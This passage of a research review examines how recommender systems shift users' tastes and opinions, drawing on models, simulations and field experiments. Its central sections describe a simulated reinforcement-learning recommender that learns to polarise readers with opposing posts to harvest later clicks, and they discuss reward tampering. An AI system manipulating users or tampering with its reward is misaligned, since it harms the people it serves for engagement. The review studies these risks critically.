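If a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and c = d = 0.1, and a user starts at one visit a day with an interest of 0.5, then over three steps interest falls to 0.475, 0.448 and 0.420, while visits rise to 1.09, 1.18 and 1.26 a day. A myopic learner would not change anything, because visits keep rising until interest drops below a/b, or 0.25. A break at the next step would lower visits to 1.13 a day but raise interest to 0.44.

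Without breaks, this user settles at 0.75 visits a day. If the service suggests a break at a share p of visits, the long-run rate is

- (c/d) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − (a/b)/(1 − p))

when this is positive. It is highest at p = 1 − 2a/b, which is 0.5 here and gives one visit a day. If b is less than twice a, the best policy is never to suggest a break. Breaks therefore help with people whom good recommendations draw back strongly.

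The benefit depends on what counts as a visit, because the long-run rate includes visits at which the service only suggests a break. At p = 0.5, the user comes once a day but sees content on only half of those visits. That is 0.5 times a day, compared with 0.75 without breaks. In these equations, breaks always reduce the number of visits with content. That may be good for the user, but a service that earns money from each video would have no reason to suggest breaks.

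The service needs two numbers for each person, a/b and c/d. Records of use without breaks give only one point on the curve, so the service can't learn both numbers from them. Saig and Rosenfeld therefore have it try breaks on some users, predict how often each person would visit at each break rate, and fit the curve to the predictions. Two break rates, one of which can be zero, are enough if the predictions are exact.

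The method was tested on 1,000 simulated users built from a public set of film ratings. The learned breaks increased visits by 5.98% over a myopic policy without breaks, close to the result of an ideal policy given the true dynamics. A simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit, did worse than the learned breaks, even with the best limit chosen in hindsight. With a slightly lower limit, it did worse than no breaks.

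Saig and Rosenfeld's guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best constant break rate. The limit grows with prediction error, random variation in behaviour, and the mismatch between the equations and real people. More data reduce the prediction error but not the mismatch. The experiment is only a mild test of that mismatch, because the simulated users follow a step-by-step version of the same equations. Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that it remains to be established how well the model fits reality.

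### Planning around users who quit

Some users leave after one bad recommendation instead of tiring gradually. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, assume that the first dislike ends the session. The system is given how common each type of user is and how likely each type is to enjoy each category of content. The current user's type is hidden, so the system estimates it and updates the estimate after every like.

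In their example, the two types of user are equally common:

| Chance of a like | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 95% | 10% |
| Category B | 79% | 81% |

A myopic system keeps showing B because B has an 80% chance of a like, compared with 52.5% for A. This gets 4.01 likes per session on average, while showing A every time gets 9.55. If the user likes the first A, the estimated probability that they are type 1 rises from 50% to 90%, and their chance of liking another A rises to 87%. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in other examples the myopic policy can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

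The gain comes entirely from type 1 users, who give 19 likes on average under the better plan. Type 2 users give an average of 0.11 likes instead of 4.26, and nine in ten of them leave after the first recommendation. The plan changes which users stay without changing anyone's tastes, like the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' example that does better by driving some readers away. A planner that maximises average likes can serve half its users much worse than a myopic planner would.

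The plan is also sensitive to errors. If type 1 users liked A only 80% of the time, showing A throughout would get 2.06 likes, about half the myopic result. It would also do worse than showing B throughout if type 1 made up less than about 21% of users. Keinan and Ben-Porat assume the system knows all these figures exactly.

### Users who respond to the recommender

People may also notice how a feed affects them and change how they use it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. The user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' opinions and, if they click, the recommended opinion.

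In a version without friends, the user's current opinion replaces the friends' opinions. Suppose the weights are 0.5 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the current one and 0.2 on the recommendation. If a user starts at 0, and every recommendation is at 1 and gets a click, the user's opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and settles at about 0.29. After two steps without clicking, it falls back to 0.04.

The *reactive* users in this model divide their probability of clicking by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from that starting point, this probability falls to zero in the long run. The recommender then no longer affects them directly, although friends who still click can pass on its influence. Reactive users also miss content they would have enjoyed, so the policy suits only people who care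 enough about keeping their original opinion. They must also know how far their opinion has moved, which may be hard if it changes slowly.

Some users try to change what the recommender shows them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer, whose songs keep them listening longer. The algorithm maximises listening time. If other users' habits make the singer the default, the listener can get calm music only by refusing the singer's songs, giving up something enjoyable each time.

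Refusing pays only if the listener looks far enough ahead. Let γ be the listener's own discount factor, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of recommendations they take into account. This must exceed

- value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

The threshold is 5 recommendations if the values are 10 and 8, and 10 recommendations if they are 10 and 9. Listeners with shorter horizons listen to the singer. The threshold is therefore highest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, though less is then at stake.

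A button that signals disinterest with little inconvenience makes this easier, because the listener can press it and still play some of the singer's songs. If pressing it lowers the listener's utility by 1, the values are 10 and 8, and the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. Without that knowledge, a learner could wrongly treat a deliberate refusal as boredom or dislike, and the satiation and drift models cannot distinguish them.

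### Habits that override goals

Shirali's listener at least makes a deliberate decision about whether to engage. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users for whom habit can decide this too. Each option has a habitual value, learned from past rewards, and a goal-directed value, calculated by planning ahead:

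- value = β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose scrolling has a habitual value of 0.9 and a goal-directed value of −0.5, while going for a walk has values of 0.2 and 0.6. The combined value gives weight β to the goal-directed value and 1 − β to the habitual one. At β = 0.3, scrolling has the higher combined value, 0.48 to 0.32. At β = 0.6, the walk does, 0.44 to 0.06.

Livella and colleagues compared two kinds of recommender on these users. The baseline had two modules that both maximised engagement. Under the baseline, most simulated users for whom nearly all content was addictive fell into excessive use. In the alternative, one module earned a point when the user accepted a recommendation, while the other earned a point when the user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use. This reduced excessive use, but many users eventually left the platform. Moderate use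 became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction.

These results come from an artificial environment in which the researchers decided which states were harmful. But both recommenders used simple learners that gave more weight to recent results, without planning ahead or explicitly modeling habit formation. The improvement came from adding a module with a different reward.

### Accommodating a shift or causing one

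A service could also use these models to exploit its users. In the satiation example, repeated plays reduce the favourite song's value almost to that of the other song. A service that earned more from the other song could deliberately overplay the favourite and then switch, with little immediate loss of the listener's enjoyment. The model of breaks could help a service find the break rate that brings people back most often, or one that leaves them with more free time.

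Better models of users, whether researchers write them or learn them from logs, don't remove the risk of manipulation. Dean and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can manipulate preferences even when its simulator accounts for how users change, because it optimises so aggressively for reward.

Dean and Morgenstern's method for holding a user's tastes steady chooses a target direction and mixes items so that the user settles there. To keep tastes steady, the target is the user's starting point, but the method also works with other targets that the available items can balance around. A news service could use the same procedure to move readers towards a political position it prefers by changing only the target.

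## A simulated recommender that polarises its readers

Dean and Morgenstern's method moves readers towards a political position only if someone picks that position as the target. The simulated recommender in Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) had no such target. It earned a reward for each click and learned to show left-wing readers right-wing posts, which made them more left-wing and so more likely to click on the left-wing posts it showed them later. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this *user tampering*, which means changing a user's opinions or tastes to increase later engagement. They use a causal diagram to argue that many recommenders could learn to do this, and the simulation as an example.

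### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of the problem an agent faces. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use three kinds of node:

- *decision nodes*, for what the agent chooses
- *chance nodes*, for the other variables that matter, such as a user's opinions
- *reward nodes*, for what the agent maximises

An arrow into a chance or reward node stands for a causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each step.

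In the example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable is a way to change its reward. The test for this incentive keeps the posts chosen by an optimal policy fixed and changes only the user's opinions, to what they would have been after some other post. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, such a change alters the expected number of clicks.

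Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, but they are not on such a path because no post can change them. An influence that brings no reward is not an incentive of this kind, even if every optimal policy has it.

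*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an arrow means one variable *can* depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that there is one. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a path that adds a thousandth of a click looks the same as one that doubles the click rate.

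### Opinions outside the recommender's records

Evans and Kasirzadeh start from the usual formulation of a recommender, in which the state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. The recommender uses this record to pick a post, and the state and the post determine the next state. The reward depends on whether the new record contains another click. A diagram of this formulation has no node for opinions, so the recommender appears to have nothing to tamper with.

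They show what is missing with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so their records are identical. But Alice is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click on it. Something outside the record therefore affects what happens next, and Evans and Kasirzadeh add a chance node at each step for the user's opinions. The new diagram contains this path:

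- post shown now → user's opinions at the next step → response to the next post → reward for the next post

The path exists whether or not the recommender explicitly represents opinions. But it ends at the reward for a *later* post, so it isn't in a myopic learner's diagram.

Evans and Kasirzadeh call tampering *learnable* if the recommender's problem gives it an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, and *exploited* if a trained policy acts on that incentive. They judge exploitation by comparison with a world where recommendations don't affect opinions. In that world, it would be pointless to show a reader posts they dislike in order to get more clicks later. Exploitation is close to what Krueger and colleagues mean by pursuing an incentive. Learnability is weaker than what they call a "revealed" incentive, because you can't tell from a diagram whether a particular training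 procedure would find the strategy.

On this account, any recommender can learn to tamper if it measures success by engagement and can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones. Evans and Kasirzadeh doubt that commercial platforms will stop measuring success by engagement. They also expect tampering outside politics. If a drinks company's advertisements feature basketball, a recommender might learn to show people basketball posts first, so that some of them take an interest in the sport and then respond to the advertisements. Some of these people may be happy with their new hobby, but it would still count as tampering, because the definition covers this way of raising engagement whether or not it harms anyone.

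### Why it isn't reward tampering

*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that produces an agent's reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the grid stores the points awarded for each kind of object, and the agent can change them by standing on certain squares. The best plan for an ordinary learner is to make rocks and diamonds each worth a point, then push them all into the goal area.

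One remedy is to have the agent judge future situations by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the stored numbers. This doesn't help with the recommender, because its reward function never changes. A click is worth one point both before and after the user becomes more partisan, but how often the user clicks changes. In reinforcement learning terms, the recommender tampers with the *transitions* from one state to the next, not with the reward function.

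One could reply that the user is part of the reward process, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues lean this way. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and say that, if true, this would be a present-day case of reward tampering. But their guarantees for the remedy require the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it can't directly affect the state of the world. A user's opinions do affect the state, since they help determine every click.

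Their remedies for an agent that deceives its own sensors don't apply to the recommender either. They base the reward on the agent's full history, or on its beliefs about what is really happening, but the recommender's records are already accurate, since the user really did click. A remedy has to address how the recommender gets clicks by changing the user's opinions, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does by changing the objective.

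### Thirty posts from three sources

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the recommender shows one user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for about 97% as much as the first. The recommender sees only six numbers: how many posts it has shown from each source, and how many of them the user clicked on. It trained on five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

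| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In this simulation, polarised users click more often on posts from their own side. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The average factor is 1.055, so 13 opposing posts roughly double the chance, up to a limit of 75%. All other click probabilities stay fixed, including all of the centrist's.

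For a strong left user, the first right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, because the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 42.2%, so it increases the expected total if at least 14 left-wing posts follow. If the recommender knew from the start who the user was, and every factor were average, its best plan would be to show 11 right-wing posts and then 19 left-wing ones, for 14.8 expected clicks. An accurate myopic learner would show left-wing posts throughout and get 12.

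Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each of about 1.6 million states. This method provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas the neural networks that large services use might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would earn more reward.

That guarantee applies only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The example of Alice and Bob was meant to show that a record of clicks does not. The six numbers also leave out the order of the posts, which matters because a click on a left-wing post means something different before and after a run of right-wing ones. The learned policy may therefore not be the best one.

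### Profiling, polarising, harvesting

Evans and Kasirzadeh ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each type of user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step. For the two left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which tested the user's reactions.
2. For about the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
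3. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users, so its policy depended on the type of user it inferred. It never used this sequence to polarise the centrist. Instead, it showed that user posts roughly in proportion to their starting tastes, probably because it couldn't identify the user with confidence. This produced about 9 clicks, compared with 12 for showing a known centrist only centrist posts. Retraining the recommender several times produced nearly the same policy.

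It also followed the three phases with four kinds of user that were not in its training. Two were more extreme, with a 50% chance of clicking on their own side's posts and 5% on anything else. The other two clicked on centrist posts 5% of the time, on one wing's posts 35% of the time and on the other's 20%.

Like cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the second phase is good evidence of tampering because it sacrifices immediate reward. Further profiling doesn't explain it well, because the recommender has already profiled the user and doesn't treat the centrist this way. Training the same learner with the polarising factor fixed at 1 would test this directly, since the second phase should then disappear.

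### A crude baseline with a similar score

For comparison, Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote a simple policy by hand. It recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. It performed about as well as the learned policy. They think this adds to the concern, because the learner repeatedly learned a policy that exploits tampering even though policies that don't can do about as well.

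A rough calculation for the strong left user helps explain the similar scores. It uses the average factor, ignores discounting, and assumes each policy identifies the user correctly by the end of its first phase. The fourth plan approximates the learned policy, and the fifth is the baseline.

| Plan | Clicks if opposing posts polarise | Clicks if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 12.0 | 12.0 |
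| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| 8 for profiling, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 8 for profiling, 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 | 10.0 |

Once the recommender has used eight posts for profiling, the right-wing posts gain it only 0.6 of a click. Tampering may add few clicks in this environment. This gives some support to Evans and Kasirzadeh's warning, since a learner that maximises clicks will take even a small gain. But it also suggests that a modest penalty could outweigh the gain. Carroll and colleagues report simulated recommenders that avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

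The baseline also causes some polarisation. About a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, and in the calculation this accounts for 1.7 of its 11.7 clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance. Although the polarisation is unintended, the baseline's score is not what a recommender would get if it left opinions unchanged, so it is an imperfect reference for measuring how many clicks are lost by making a recommender safe.

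A third possibility, however, is that the similar scores understate how much a recommender that knew its users well would gain from tampering. The learned policy uses a quarter of the episode to find out who the user is. A service with years of records on each person could skip most of that and come closer to the 14.8 clicks in the table, nearly a quarter more than the most it could get from left-wing posts alone.

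The recommender also loses little by tampering in the simulation, because users can't leave. If each right-wing post had a 3% chance of making the strong left user quit for good, and left-wing posts carried no such risk, showing even one right-wing post would not be worthwhile for the recommender. Real users do get annoyed, and in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model a single disliked recommendation ends the session.

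Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest keeping some long-term planning by combining several models, one for each group with a stake in the recommendations, such as users, content creators and society at large. Only the model for users' engagement would be myopic, while the others could plan ahead. But the interests of these groups overlap. A writer's income depends on readers' clicks, so a model that planned on behalf of writers could have much the same incentive to change readers. Keeping one model myopic may not be enough either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeatedly retraining and tuning a system on short-term measures might push it towards long-term manipulation, much as the outer loops did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

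### The rule for how readers respond

The recommender learned its strategy on its own, but the strategy works because the researchers assumed that opposing posts polarise readers. They based this assumption on *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment in which Democrats and Republicans spent a month following Twitter accounts that shared messages from the other side. The experiment measured attitudes on a seven-point scale. The simulation turns the result into a rise of about 5.5% in the chance of a click after every opposing post, which goes well beyond what the experiment measured. Experiments also disagree on the direction of the effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, where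 news from the other side reduced hostility between the camps.

Evans and Kasirzadeh call their simulation highly abstracted and ask for versions with deep Q-learning, longer episodes, more sources and users who respond more realistically. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) models users in more detail. Users' beliefs lie between −1 and 1, and some users are more malleable than others. Their engagement grows with each click and also affects how far their beliefs shift. A factor of 1 − belief² shrinks further shifts towards an extreme, so a user at 0.9 moves about a quarter as far as a similar user at 0.5. But opposing content still generally pushes these users towards the extremes, so the model refines Evans and Kasirzadeh's central assumption without testing it.

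In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), reinforcement learning steers opinions on a simulated network built with data from the review site Yelp. The algorithm's goal was to produce chosen opinions, so the result shows that it can control simulated users, but not that seeking clicks leads to tampering as a by-product. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023), simulated readers of 40,000 annotated news articles rapidly encountered more extreme content as the recommender evolved. An intervention based on calibration, which keeps recommendations in proportion to a reader's interests, slowed the process but didn't stop it. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), recommendations made opinions more extreme under most settings, and they changed opinions most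 in the settings where they attracted the most extra clicks.

De Pasquale and colleagues assume that opinions move towards whatever people see, the reverse of Evans and Kasirzadeh's rule. A planning recommender would then have no reason to show right-wing posts to left-wing readers. It could polarise them with left-wing posts, which a myopic recommender would also choose because they get the most clicks straight away. The two recommenders could therefore show exactly the same posts, whereas the tampering in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation is easy to recognise because it loses clicks at first.

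## What field experiments show about real users

Experiments on real users can help show whether people move towards what they see or away from it. Companies have run some on their own services and recorded what people did next. Academic researchers have more often changed the feeds of paid volunteers and then asked about their opinions. In these experiments, recommendations readily changed what people watched, but effects on political attitudes were mostly small or undetectable. The clearest exceptions were on X (formerly Twitter).

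### Preference amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a myopic recommender whose users grow fonder of what they already like. The system gives each item a score s for each user and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts its estimate of the user to fit the responses. The user's true chance of liking an item is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

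- true chance = σ(s) + γ × a × r(s)

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to recommendations, between 0 and 1, and r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) is the drift in taste. The factor a is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like an item with a score of 0.5, but the true chance is 79%. The system gets more likes than predicted, so it raises the score. Negative scores fall in the same way. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every dimension the system uses, its estimate of the user becomes more extreme at every step. Only an estimate of zero, meaning no preference, would stay the same, and the slightest preference moves the system away from it.

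The theorem doesn't give the speed of this process. At a score of 2, the predicted chance is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.6%, so by then there is little left to amplify. The result also follows rather directly from the assumption about users. In the model, a person's taste depends only on the system's current score, so if the system wrongly gave a favourite song a negative score, the person would come to dislike it. Real people have tastes of their own, which might halt the drift.

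The researchers also ran a live test on a Facebook video recommender. Videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of what the selected users saw over a week. These videos broke none of Facebook's rules. For the treatment group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The company's summary for general readers, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), reports the increase as 2% rather than "up to" 2%.

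The test measured exposure and interactions, not tastes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. If these users had come to crave what the recommender kept showing them, they would probably interact less when they saw less of it. But interactions may be a poor measure of cravings, because people may enjoy watching a mildly indecent video without wanting to like it in public. Multiplying scores by a fixed number should reduce exposure at once, so the widening gap suggests that something else was adapting too, possibly the recommender, its users or both.

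### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) tracked both recommendations and users' responses to them during an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day. For a campaign on the platform, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Once a clip had appeared in someone's feed, the boost ended for that person. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 untreated ones.

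The treated group used the app 14.75% more at night during the campaign and 2.18% more overall. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks. Night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them more, and after the boost ended, it kept using what it had learned. On this account, the lasting change was in the recommender's model of these users, whose tastes stayed the same.

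The effect is surprisingly large. The boost got a clip to only about 16% of the treated users who wouldn't otherwise have seen one. If the boost worked entirely through the clips, which were generally under thirty seconds long, it increased these users' night use by 93%. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which is reassuring about the experiment's design, but a result this large needs replication.

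### Changed users or a changed model

To separate the recommender's part from the user's, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two factors:

- videos watched = videos recommended × share of those recommended that the user watches

For example, the control group received about 17.5 videos about games a day and watched 6.5 of them. During the campaign, the treated group received 7.3% more of these videos and watched 10.0% more, so the share watched rose by about 2.5%. The treated group also received 1.5% fewer videos about cars but watched 1.8% more.

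Across 38 categories, the *recommended* share rose most in those that the platform already tended to show to fans of celebrity entertainment. The share that people *watched* rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. These results don't fit well with the idea that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity culture, because people should then have become more interested in celebrity-related categories in particular. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had updated its model of these users and was also choosing better videos within each category.

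This is suggestive, but each factor could reflect changes in both the recommender and the user. A recommender responds to what people watch, so a user whose tastes had changed would soon get different recommendations too. A higher share watched could result from better recommendations or a keener viewer. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out that the clips strengthened people's general attachment to the platform, but they point out that viewing of live streams, which a different part of the app supplies, didn't change. This is fair evidence against a general attachment, but weaker evidence against a new habit of watching short videos late at night, and the effect on night use lasted longest.

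A cleaner test would restore the recommender's pre-campaign profiles for half of the treated users after the campaign. If their viewing fell back to the control group's level, the campaign had changed the model, whereas if it stayed high, the campaign had probably changed the users themselves. Google's post-periods for advertisements use the same reasoning.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A recommendation can also have a lasting effect through the user's account settings, as an experiment on X found. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic feed or one that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The final sample had 4,965 people.

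Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the roughly 3,800 who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility towards the other party (*affective polarisation*).

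The follow lists help to explain this asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so part of its influence remained in their feeds. Past recommendations can therefore affect what a person sees today through the follow list, which is separate from both the person's tastes and the recommender's estimate of them.

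Another possible cause of the asymmetry is that people using the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality. The sample was also too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, though the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents.

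### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiments on feeds found no detectable effect on users' political opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This lowered engagement and considerably changed the political content that people saw. It had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, which the researchers measured between two weeks and three months after the start. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two related experiments published in 2023. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made people's opinions measurably less polarised.

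These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking keeps people polarised from week to week and that a different ranking would make them less so. They are weaker evidence about the algorithms' original effects, because the participants had already been using them. On X, too, an experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect on opinions. It is unknown whether switching an algorithm *on* would have changed opinions on Facebook, and the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured may be specific to X.

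The timing of an experiment may also matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch from a platform's algorithmic feed to a chronological one, month by month. The chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested recommendations more directly by building a website resembling YouTube and filling it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Slanted menus had three videos that took the same side as the one just watched, while balanced menus had two. Sessions lasted 23 minutes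 on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately after it. In a fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants.

Slanted menus raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. They also led one group of moderates to stay 7.3 minutes longer and another to leave 4.9 minutes sooner.

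Almost all the estimated effects of slanted menus on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were a shift of 0.03 among conservatives and one of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than constant ones. Whether the first video was liberal or conservative did influence moderates in some conditions, so the survey could detect persuasion.

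This is good evidence that a slanted menu doesn't radicalise people in a single sitting. But the menus changed viewing only slightly. Each person made at most four choices, so a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. The recommendations also came from YouTube's general network of related videos, and the website didn't learn from each participant, so the experiment lacked the feedback loop modelled in the simulations.

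### Changing what the feed contains

An experiment can produce a stronger contrast by selecting posts for their content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that did this on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in another. Each experiment had its own control group.

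| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each change in warmth with about three years of the long-term growth in US partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects may be much smaller, although the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, as expected, which makes a real effect more plausible. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but not in the survey the day after the experiment ended. Because that survey was so soon, nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

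Engagement didn't change significantly, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that any effect would be small. Their data don't quite support that, because people shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts instead of 0.52%, and even this difference wasn't significant. The study could easily have missed an effect that a platform would care about.

In a later, larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and tested five alternative rankings, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. It reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement.

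*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) changed whom people followed and left the ranking alone. During the 2024 US elections, researchers used quizzes about five video creators' content to give young adults an incentive to follow those creators. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy attitudes to the left, compared with following non-political ones. The political balance of the rest of their media diet stayed roughly the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that sustained exposure to chosen content changes opinions.

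Where these experiments find an effect on attitudes, people mostly move towards what they see. Seeing more conservative posts made X users more conservative, progressive creators moved their followers to the left, and hostile posts made people more hostile. The Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, on which Evans and Kasirzadeh based their simulated readers, is an exception.

### Engagement and what people say they want

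Companies' live tests usually treat higher engagement as a sign that people like the service more. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from.

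The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see the tweets they were shown, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06, but preferred the chronological selection of political tweets, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, however, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

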